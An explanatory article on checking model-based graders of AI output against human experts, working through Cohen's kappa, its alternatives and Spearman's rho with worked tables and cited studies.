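# Checking model-based graders against human experts with Cohen's kappa and Spearman's rho

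## Why a model that grades open-ended work must be checked against experts

A model-based grader is a large language model (LLM) that marks the work of another AI system, an arrangement many researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use such graders on essays, legal analyses, research reports and other output that has no answer key. The grader receives the output with written marking instructions and returns a verdict, such as a pass or fail or a score from 1 to 5. Because there is no answer key to check these verdicts against, evaluators find out how far to trust the grader by asking qualified people to mark some of the same outputs and comparing the two sets of marks. Two common statistics for the comparison are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on categories, and Spearman's rho, which measures agreement on rank order.

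Model-based grading is appealing mostly because it saves money and time. RAND, the American research organisation, names the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the main constraint on evaluating language models at scale. It also says that existing substitutes suffer from bias, low robustness and poor alignment with expert judgement, especially in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

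Researchers have adopted model-based graders much faster than they have checked them against human judgment. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on natural language generation, the branch of computing concerned with programs that write text. Before 2023, fewer than 1 percent of the papers used a model-based grader. In 2025, 46 percent did, slightly more than the 43 percent that used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with a model-based grader, only 254 (37.4 percent) compared its marks with human ones. Another 179 collected both kinds of mark but reported no comparison, although about three quarters of these probably could have made one, because their human and model marks shared at least one criterion.

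### Criteria with an oracle and criteria without

A criterion is one stated requirement that someone marks an output against. Some criteria have an algorithmic oracle, a program that can compute the correct mark. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a unit test can run the function and check the result. If the task is to find a company's third-quarter revenue, a program can compare the answer with the published number.

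Searching for keywords can't settle whether a legal memo meets the criterion "identifies the decisive issue". The memo might mention that issue in passing but build its argument on another, or identify it in words that nobody anticipated. A competent lawyer can tell by reading the memo. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark on which models write appeal-court judgments, used a model to grade the judgments on similar criteria, including legal application and logical reasoning. Four legal experts independently reviewed 50 cases as a check.

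Grading code can also be wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including grading code that expected 96.124991… and failed the answer "96.12". After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, it scored 95 percent. Someone could find the rounding fault by reading the code, but when a model-based grader misjudges legal reasoning, there is no such line to correct, and its errors come to light only when someone who knows the subject checks its grades.

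The guide sorts graders into three types:

| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based | Text matching, unit tests, checks on the final state | Fast, cheap, reproducible | Fails valid answers that take an unexpected form |
| Model-based | Scoring against a rubric, comparing two outputs | Copes with free-form work, scales well | Varies from run to run, costs more than code, needs calibration against people |
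| Human | Expert review, spot checks | Sets the standard for the others | Slow, expensive, short of qualified people |

Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly, for validation. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, is stricter and would never give a model a question that code can settle, such as whether a file exists, because that adds cost and variance but no information. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar point out in *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, that a check code can decide needs no human labels. Experts should therefore spend their time on checks that require judgement, which do need human labels.

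### What there is to grade

Many of the systems under test are now agents, which work in many steps and use tools such as web search or a code editor. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader's marks can change depending on whether it is given the transcript or the outcome.

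The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, defines a rubric in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a grading framework that domain experts help to develop, with discrete scoring levels and explicit criteria for each level. The simplest rubric is a list of criteria, each of which an output passes or fails.

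A rubric alone is not enough to grade a research report. A grader has a firm basis for checking whether the retrieved sources support each claim and whether the report covers a list of key facts. But "comprehensive" means different things in a market scan and a scientific review, and experts may disagree about whether a given synthesis qualifies. For such work, Anthropic recommends frequently calibrating the grader against expert judgement. *TAG* (2026), which describes a framework for agents that generate documents and other artifacts, explains the risk of skipping this calibration. In the manual workflow, an expert reviews every artifact before it ships. If a model takes over the review and accepts work the expert would have rejected, the process loses its quality control along with the bottleneck.

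Government bodies have fairly recently come to the same view. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and counts this among the most important changes in procedure when automated grading replaces human grading. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance that was open until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

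### Three meanings of "calibration"

Writers on the subject all recommend calibration, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Calibrating a grader can mean measuring how well its marks agree with those of experts, without changing the grader. The outputs that both the experts and the grader mark for this purpose make up the calibration sample.

Calibrating can also mean adjusting the grader until it agrees with the experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the usual loop: running the grader on items that experts have already scored, counting the exact matches and measuring the average size of the misses, studying the mismatches, changing the prompt, and repeating. The paper reports six rounds. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, used a target other than agreement. Each grader's prompt was rewritten until the grader was at least as strict as the majority of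 human reviewers, because the graders filtered material for the benchmark and its developers preferred losing a good item to admitting a bad one.

In the remaining sense, which comes from probability, a forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to graders with a measure called expected calibration error. The evaluator groups the marks by the grader's stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of marks that match the human ones, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A grader can have a low calibration error and still mark badly. For example, a grader that states 60 percent confidence in every mark and matches the experts on 60 percent of them has an error of zero, but gets 40 percent of its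 marks wrong.

### Three scales for the marks

A grader may mark pass or fail, give an ordered score such as 1 to 5, or pick the better of two outputs. The format affects which statistic makes sense.

Husain and Shankar argue for pass/fail grading because, on a numeric scale, people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, they choose the middle when a decision is hard, and detecting a real difference takes a larger sample. Where degree matters, Husain and Shankar would split the question into several binary ones, such as whether each of five expected facts is present. Jarmak mostly agrees, but accepts scores when the decision depends on degree and markers can apply the description of each level reliably.

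Preferences suit work that is easier to compare than to score. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people judged each of ten pairs of research reports that AI systems had written. They used the same criteria as the grader. The organisers randomised the order and hid which method had produced each report. A preference shows which report is better, but not whether either is good.

### How to carry out the check

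The first step is to word the criterion, and the experts should have the main say in it. "High quality" lets each marker apply their own standard. Jarmak contrasts it with a rule that an output passes if it contains every requested behaviour, breaks no stated constraint and makes no factual claim that the supplied record fails to support. Anthropic's test of whether a task is clear enough is that two domain experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict.

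Jarmak wants the rubric written before anyone labels anything, but Husain and Shankar warn that reviewers who start from a detailed rubric overlook problems outside it. They also warn of "criteria drift," in which reviewers change their idea of good work as they read. Both concerns are sound, and a team can address both by drafting the rubric from one batch of outputs, finalizing its wording, and then checking the grader against experts on a new batch.

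The sample used to check a grader should represent the work it will face, but a representative sample may contain very few failures. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a model to help decide whether citations were real, with a preregistered rule that required at least 90 percent agreement with blind hand-checked labels. Agreement was 96 percent, but that figure could not rule out a grader that called every citation real. The study therefore added a second sample of 150 citations, deliberately rich in fabrications. The system caught 78 percent of the 73 citations that the human labeller judged fabricated. An enriched sample shows much more about rare failures, but evaluators must reweight it before using it to describe performance on ordinary work.

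The experts then mark the sample independently of one another and without seeing the grader's verdicts, because asking them to correct those verdicts may bias their marks towards the grader's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with a model's suggested labels and some without. The model was scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct labels that the model found with the share of its labels that were correct. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Simple inattention doesn't explain the gap, since annotators with suggestions failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as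 those without. The annotators were crowdworkers, and the paper leaves open whether experts are harder to sway. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the general pattern the rubber-stamp effect and predicts that it will worsen as reviewers tire.

Blind marking is not hard to arrange. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, one author labelled 504 answers from written scoring rules without seeing two graders' verdicts or knowing which model wrote each answer. The graders had disagreed on half of the answers and agreed on the other half. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed every error the graders shared.

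Once the experts have labeled the outputs, the team runs the grader on the same outputs and compares the two sets of labels. The comparison should use the label from which the published result is calculated. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the graders combine several small decisions into one final label. Most of the small decisions could be right while the final label is wrong, so raters checked the final labels.

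The first comparison is usually disappointing, so someone revises the grader's prompt. Each revision fits the grader more closely to the items that guided it, even if none of them appears in the prompt, and after enough rounds the grader may do well on those items and badly on new ones. A team can avoid this by dividing the sample beforehand, revising on one part, and testing once, at the end, on a part not used to write or revise the prompt. Husain and Shankar suggest using 10 to 20 percent of the labelled items as examples for the prompt, 40 to 45 percent for revision, and the rest for the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reserves only 20 to 30 percent for the final run, but its rule of thumb is for tuning the system under test, and it adds that absolute numbers usually matter more than percentages. For a grader, the final part must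 contain enough failures to show how the grader treats them, and Husain and Shankar would like 30 to 50.

A random split can still leak information. If five outputs answer the same question and three are in the revision part, the two in the final test are hardly new, so Jarmak keeps related items in the same part. If the team revises the prompt after a bad final test, the next final test needs fresh items. The grader must also be checked again if the team changes the grader model, rewords a criterion or moves to another subject.

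### An example with 100 research reports

Suppose a team grades AI-written research reports pass or fail on the criterion "states its main uncertainty". A report that forecasts sales of a new drug might pass if it says the whole forecast depends on the result of an ongoing trial, but it would fail if it only closed with a paragraph of general caveats. A search for the word "uncertain" could not distinguish these two cases.

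Experts mark 100 reports, one agreed label for each, and the grader marks the same 100. The experts pass 80 and the grader passes 85. The figures are hypothetical, and they break down as follows:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The grader and the experts gave different marks to 15 reports, even though their totals look close. The grader gave credit to ten of these reports in which the experts found no adequate statement of the main uncertainty, and denied it to five in which the experts did find one.

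## What Cohen's kappa measures and when it misleads

Statisticians call a table like the one for the 100 research reports a confusion matrix. It counts items by the grader's mark and the expert's mark, treating the expert's mark as the right answer. Every statistic of agreement on pass/fail marks is calculated from the table's four counts.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the grader's mark matches the experts' mark. Of 100 reports, the grader and the experts both passed 75 and both failed 10, so they agreed on 85 percent. Prevalence is the share of items that the experts pass, here 80 percent. Sensitivity is the share of expert passes that the grader also passes (75 of 80, or 0.94). Specificity is the share of expert fails that the grader also fails (10 of 20, or 0.50). Despite the 85 percent agreement, the grader catches only half of the reports that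 omit their main uncertainty.

Some writers swap these names. Jarmak describes a grader that flags 32 of 40 defective outputs. She calls this 80 percent a true-positive rate because she counts a defect as the positive class. If a pass is the positive class, the same 80 percent is the specificity.

Percent agreement can be high even for a grader that ignores what it is grading. A program that printed "pass" for each of the 100 reports without reading them would match the experts on the 80 they passed. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, gives an example with human observers. Observer C answers "No" to everything and agrees with Observer A on 80 percent of cases, as often as Observer B does. Observer D's answers are statistically unrelated to A's, yet they agree on 68 percent of cases.

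### How kappa allows for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to account for chance agreement. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated.

Suppose someone dealt out the grader's 85 passes and 15 fails to the 100 reports at random. The experts pass 80 percent of the reports, so on average 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent would get a pass from both sides. Another 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 percent would get a fail from both. The marks would therefore match on 71 reports by luck alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the grader achieved:

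kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48

The grader got 14 more matches than expected by chance, out of a possible 29 more. Kappa is 1 if the marks match on every item, 0 if they match as often as expected by chance, and negative if they match less often.

The program that always prints "pass" has an observed agreement of 0.80 and an expected agreement of 1 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.80, so its kappa is zero. If the experts had passed all 100 reports too, the sample would contain no failures and could not show whether the grader would recognise one. Observed and expected agreement would both be 1, and the formula would give zero divided by zero. Jarmak points out that kappa is then undefined, not perfect.

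Now compare the research reports with another sample of 100, in which the experts pass half:

| | Research reports | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 75 | 43 |
| Only the grader passes | 10 | 8 |
| Only the experts pass | 5 | 7 |
| Both fail | 10 | 42 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected agreement | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.84 |

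The grader disagrees with the expert labels on 15 items in each sample. Kappa is higher in the balanced sample partly because chance alone would produce only 50 matches there, compared with 71 in the other sample. The difference in kappa also reflects a real difference in performance, since the grader catches most of the failures in the balanced sample.

Kappa does not distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails. If the 10 and the 5 in the research-report column were swapped, the grader would wrongly pass five reports and wrongly fail ten. Kappa would still be 0.48, because the formula treats the two raters alike and ignores which one is the reference, but sensitivity would fall to 0.88 and specificity would rise to 0.67. Anyone deciding whether to trust a pass needs those two figures as well.

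### The prevalence paradox

Kappa can change a great deal while the grader stays the same. Take a grader that correctly marks 90 percent of expert passes and 90 percent of expert fails, and give it samples that differ only in how many outputs deserve to pass:

| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
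| 90% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

When nearly everything passes, two sets of marks dealt out at random will mostly coincide, so expected agreement climbs towards the observed figure. With p for prevalence and q for the share that the grader passes, the original formula can be rearranged to show the dependence:

kappa = 2p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

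The term p(1 − p) is largest at a prevalence of one half and falls to zero at either extreme. An imperfect grader's kappa shrinks with it, however skilled the grader is. The other bracket in the numerator measures skill, and it is zero for any grader whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, such as one that passes everything or one that tosses a coin.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an extreme case in which two raters classify 125 people. Both say a trait is present in 118 of them, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94 percent of the people, yet kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers this contrary to intuition and an instance of the paradoxes that Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990, in which high agreement goes with low kappa.

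Researchers disagree about whether kappa's dependence on prevalence is a defect. Gwet thinks kappa misestimates chance agreement when prevalence is near 0 or 100 percent. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, answer that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on agreement. If two raters each pass 90 percent of items, they can disagree on at most 20 percent, so 80 percent agreement is the worst possible result. The same agreement would be fairly good if each rater passed 50 percent.

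For a model-based grader, the low kappa is often a useful warning. At 99 percent prevalence, 990 of 1,000 outputs are good, and the 90-percent grader from the table wrongly fails 99 of them while catching 9 of the 10 bad ones. Only 9 of its 108 fail verdicts are right, so a team that acted on those verdicts would be wrong more than nine times in ten. A kappa of 0.14 reflects this better than an agreement of 90 percent.

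A grader with a low kappa on this sample may be just as good as one with a kappa of 0.80 on a balanced sample. Jarmak concludes that kappas from samples with different prevalences are not directly comparable, and that a kappa published without the category frequencies leaves out the quantities that determined it. Evaluators who deliberately enrich a sample with failures can therefore change kappa without changing the grader. Going from 95 percent prevalence to 50 percent raises this grader's kappa from 0.43 to 0.80. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same as long as the added failures are about as hard to spot as ordinary ones, so an evaluator can estimate both on the enriched sample and put them into the rearranged formula with the prevalence expected in ordinary work.

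### When the grader is more lenient than the experts

Kappa can also mislead by rising when the grader and the experts pass different shares of the outputs. Suppose they agree on 60 of 100 outputs, passing 30 and failing 30. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, each side passes 50 outputs, expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20. If the grader instead passes all 40 disputed outputs, it passes 70 and the experts pass 30, so it overstates the pass rate by 40 percentage points. Yet expected agreement drops to 0.42, and kappa rises to 0.31.

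This happens because Cohen's calculation takes each rater's own pass rate as given. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) dropped kappa from a later version of *Judging the Judges*, objecting that it adjusts for average differences between raters, which a comparison with humans should detect. They switched to Scott's pi, an older statistic that uses the same formula but pools the two pass rates before calculating expected agreement. Pi is 0.20 in both versions of the example.

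Their data also show that a grader can have high percent agreement with humans and still mark quite differently from them. They had language models mark short answers to trivia questions and compared the marks with human annotators' marks. One grader, Llama-3 8B, agreed with the humans on well over 80 percent of answers on average, but its pi was only about 0.59. For one of the nine models tested, it marked 82.75 percent of the answers correct, while the humans accepted 56.5 percent.

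Pi and kappa are identical when the two pass rates are equal, and nearly identical when they are close. For the research reports, where the pass rates are 85 and 80 percent, both are 0.48. The choice between them therefore rarely matters for a grader that is roughly as strict as the experts. If the grader is much more lenient or strict, reporting the two pass rates is more informative than reporting either coefficient.

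### A kappa of 0.09 at 77.6 percent agreement

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a real example from agent evaluation. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about what an agent must do during a run, which a program can check against the record of the agent's tool calls. One rule, on grounding, requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's final answer to appear somewhere in the output of the tools it used.

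Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code, and gathered 1,917 usable records. To test the grounding rule, they gave each record, along with the question and answer, to a model-based grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The grader decided, over five separate calls, whether the record supported every factual claim in the answer. The rule and the grader agreed on 77.6 percent of the records, but kappa was 0.09.

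The published rates are enough to reproduce this. The grader called 6.4 percent of the answers grounded and the rule called 20.9 percent grounded, so:

expected agreement = 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 0.754

kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.022 / 0.246 = 0.09

The three percentages also determine the four cells of the agreement table. Both methods called about 2.5 percent of the answers grounded and about 75 percent ungrounded. Only the rule called the answer grounded in about 18 percent of cases, and only the grader did in about 4 percent. Almost all the agreement comes from answers that both methods called ungrounded. That label was so common that the two would have agreed on three quarters of the records by chance.

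Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to class imbalance and conclude that the grader treats the rule as necessary for grounding but not sufficient. The cells don't fit that conclusion, because if passing the rule were necessary, nearly every answer the grader accepted would also have passed the rule, and only about two in five did. Class imbalance also explains only part of the low kappa. With the same two rates but complete overlap, kappa would have been 0.41.

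One known source of mismatch is that an answer with no names or numbers, such as a refusal, automatically passes the rule because there is nothing to look up. The 0.09 means that the rule and the grader were picking out different answers, but we can't tell from it which was right more often, because neither was a human expert.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

On a scale with more than two levels, a grader can miss by a little or a lot, and plain kappa counts both as simple disagreements. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the statistic to give partial credit. Each cell of the table gets a weight w, from 1 for an exact match down to 0 for the worst possible miss:

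weighted kappa = (Σ wO − Σ wE) / (1 − Σ wE)

Here O is the share of items observed in a cell and E is the share expected by chance, which is the product of the cell's row and column shares. The sums run over all the cells. Two sets of weights are common. For scores i and j on a scale with k levels:

linear: w = 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1)

quadratic: w = 1 − (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

On a three-point scale, a one-level miss gets 0.5 credit under linear weights and 0.75 under quadratic weights, and a two-level miss gets no credit under either. On a five-point scale, a one-level miss gets 0.75 credit under linear weights and 0.94 under quadratic weights.

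To see the effect, suppose two graders each score 100 reports from 1 to 3 on how well they weigh their evidence. The experts score the same reports. The columns show the experts' scores:

| Grader's score | Grader A: experts 1 | Grader A: experts 2 | Grader A: experts 3 | Grader B: experts 1 | Grader B: experts 2 | Grader B: experts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 13 |
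| 2 | 7 | 25 | 8 | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Grader A and Grader B each match the experts exactly on 65 reports, and each uses the three scores 30, 40 and 30 times, as the experts do. Both therefore have an expected exact agreement of 0.34 and a plain kappa of 0.47. But Grader A misses by two levels on 5 reports and Grader B on 25, where a two-level miss means giving the top score to a report that the experts scored lowest, or the reverse.

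For Grader A with linear weights, the weighted observed agreement is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.80. Chance alone would put 48 percent of reports one level apart, so the weighted expected agreement is 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.58. Weighted kappa is 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52. The other figures follow in the same way:

| | Plain kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
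| Grader B | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Quadratic weights separate the graders most because they penalize a two-level miss four times as heavily as a one-level miss, while linear weights penalize it twice as heavily. They also bring kappa closer to a correlation. Readers can learn little from a published "kappa of 0.58" on an ordered scale unless they know the weights, and an evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the results can pick ones that make the grader look better.

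The weights don't have to follow either formula. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses an example reported by Westlund and Kurland in 1953, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on only 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg, and plain kappa is 0.21. In another 38 cases, one neurologist said "certain" and the other "probable". If those count as full agreement, weighted kappa is 0.33, which may be more relevant to a decision about treatment. An evaluator whose experts care mainly about the line between acceptable and unacceptable work could likewise choose weights that treat disagreements on the same side of that line as agreement.

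Merging levels also changes kappa. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, another set of York teaching notes, explains that combining neighbouring levels of an ordered scale tends to raise kappa when most errors fall just beside the true level, and to lower it when errors are unrelated to the true level. The two graders show a similar pattern. If scores 2 and 3 both become a pass, Grader A's kappa rises from 0.47 to 0.52 and Grader B's drops to 0.29. So a kappa calculated on a five-point scale doesn't apply to a pass/fail result derived from that scale.

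### Verbal bands

Landis and Koch also supplied the labels that many researchers still use to interpret kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa so that they could discuss the two neurologists' diagnoses in consistent terms. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and described them as benchmarks for that specific example. Even in that example, kappa for the Winnipeg patients is 0.208 to three decimals, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair".

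The bands work even worse as pass marks for graders. A grader that gets 90 percent of passes and 90 percent of fails right is "substantial" at 50 percent prevalence, "moderate" at 90 percent and "slight" at 99 percent. Changing the weights moves Grader B from "moderate" to "slight". The research-report grader is also rated "moderate", although it passes half of the reports that the experts failed. That error rate is tolerable if a person reads every report afterwards, but probably not if the grader's decision is final.

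Jarmak rejects a universal threshold and ties the acceptable level of kappa to the decision being made, the prevalence and number of the categories, and the consequences of disagreement. This seems right. We can calculate from the table that a kappa of 0.48 represents 14 of the 29 possible matches beyond chance, and how kappa would change at another prevalence. But whether the grader is good depends on how much harm a wrong pass does and whether the experts' labels deserve to be the standard, which the table doesn't show.

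### AC1, prevalence-adjusted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa, most of which keep its formula and change the expected agreement. The table applies three of them to the two samples of 100 and to the program that passes all the research reports unread:

| | Research reports | Balanced sample | Program that always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% | 80% |
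| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

The choice makes no difference on the balanced sample. It matters when one mark dominates, and that case led people to look for a replacement for kappa.

**Prevalence-adjusted kappa** sets expected agreement at one half for any pass/fail scale, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. With q categories, expected agreement is 1/q. Several researchers devised this coefficient independently, and it is also called the G-index or the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. Its appeal is that it can stay stable when prevalence changes. Gwet shows that this happens if each rater is equally good at recognising passes and fails and the raters' errors are independent, because their agreement then doesn't depend on prevalence. But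 on a pass/fail scale, the coefficient only rescales percent agreement, and it gives 0.60 to the program that reads nothing. Critics have also objected that a researcher could raise it by adding categories that nobody uses. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, dismisses this as malpractice that no statistic should be expected to prevent.

**AC1** uses a different model of chance agreement. Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right category or guesses, and that only guesses can produce agreement by luck. When at least one of two raters guesses at random between pass and fail, they agree half the time. Guesses can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the marks divide, reasoning that guessing pushes the split towards fifty-fifty. If π is the average of the two pass rates, the estimated share of guesses is 4π(1 − π)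 and expected agreement is half of that, 2π(1 − π). For the research reports, π is 0.825, expected agreement is 0.29 and AC1 is 0.79. Kappa calculates chance agreement as if all the marks were unrelated, and Gwet considers the result far too high when the raters clearly know what they are doing.

The practical argument for AC1 is that it stays close to percent agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, examined pairs of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, the pairs agreed on 88 to 100 percent of cases, but the lowest kappa was 0.565, while the AC1 for the same pair was 0.757. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends switching to AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than about 60 percent of the cases, which would include the research reports and many other samples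 of AI output.

In their reply, Vach and Gerke point out that the term 2π(1 − π) in AC1's formula is the probability that two unrelated raters who both pass a share π of items will *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a fixed level of agreement it rises as prevalence becomes more extreme, whereas kappa falls. If two raters each pass 90 percent of items and disagree as much as those rates allow, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because his test defined the "true" agreement within the framework from which he had derived AC1. They leave open whether AC1 might have a separate use with its own scale of interpretation, but they want researchers to stop applying the Landis and Koch labels to it. In the study of clinicians, applying those labels to AC1 changed the same pair's agreement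 from "moderate" to "substantial".

For model-based graders, Vach and Gerke's position is stronger. AC1 assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is right, but a language model can be consistently and confidently wrong. For example, a grader that passes everything never guesses and misses every failure, yet its AC1 is 0.76, higher than the 0.70 of a grader that catches 84 percent of failures.

**Krippendorff's alpha**, common in communication research, pools the raters' category frequencies, as Scott's pi does. It then raises observed agreement by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows; for the 100 research reports, agreement rises from 0.850 to 0.851. Klaus Krippendorff objects that kappa's baseline, statistical independence, has little to do with how people code material. Alpha also handles more than two raters and missing marks, which is useful when each expert labels only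 part of a sample. According to the handbook chapter, however, nobody has documented any benefit from the small-sample adjustment, and pi, which alpha closely follows, has much the same limitations as kappa. With two raters and no missing marks, alpha adds little to kappa except a penalty for different pass rates, which is why the program that passes everything gets −0.11 rather than zero.

Each of these coefficients still combines two kinds of error into a single number. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* makes a related criticism in medicine, that kappa measures agreement relative to chance, while a clinician wants to know how often a colleague would reach the same conclusion. Readers of a grader's verdicts want to know much the same thing, separately for passes and fails. For the research reports, the experts would overturn 10 of the grader's 85 passes and 5 of its 15 fails.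 Kappa is still worth reporting beside such figures, since it shows when a grader does no better than its pass rate would predict. If a study reports all four counts, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. The two pass rates and the percent agreement are enough to recover those counts, as they were for *AgentLTL*.

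## What Spearman's rho measures and how to choose between the statistics

Kappa measures how well the grader's marks agree with the experts' marks, but for some purposes only the order matters. A team that wants the best of ten drafts can use a grader that scores everything one point too high, because the best draft still gets the highest score. Spearman's rho measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when items ranked higher in one tend to be neither higher nor lower in the other.

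Rho is the Pearson correlation of ranks. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. With x for the experts' scores, y for the grader's, and bars for the averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Rho applies the same formula to the scores' ranks, counted from 1 for the lowest, instead of to the scores themselves. Ranking discards the distances between scores. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains that rho is therefore 1 whenever the two rankings match, even if the intervals between the scores differ.

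### Ties and the shortcut formula

On a five-point scale, many items get the same score. Tied items share the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill, as in these five reports:

| Report | Experts' score | Grader's score | Experts' rank | Grader's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

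The average rank is 3. Multiplying each expert rank's deviation from 3 by the matching grader rank's deviation and adding the products gives 8. The squared deviations add up to 9.5 for the experts and 9 for the grader, so rho = 8 / √(9.5 × 9) = 0.87.

Textbooks often give a shortcut, in which d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

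The shortcut assumes that each rank from 1 to n occurs exactly once. In that case, the squared deviations add up to n(n² − 1)/12, which is 10 for five reports. Ties make the sum smaller, but the shortcut still uses the value for untied ranks. Here it gives 0.875 instead of 0.865, which hardly matters.

The shortcut's error is large when there are many ties. In the sample of 100 research reports marked pass or fail, the experts' 20 fails all share rank 10.5 and their 80 passes share rank 60.5. The grader's 15 fails share rank 8 and its 85 passes share rank 58. The true rho is 0.49, but the shortcut gives 0.78. For the program that passes every report unread, rho is undefined because its ranks don't vary, yet the shortcut gives 0.76. Evaluators should always calculate rho from average ranks with the Pearson formula.

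### What rho ignores

Suppose experts score four reports 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the grader gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 |
| Exact agreement | 0 |
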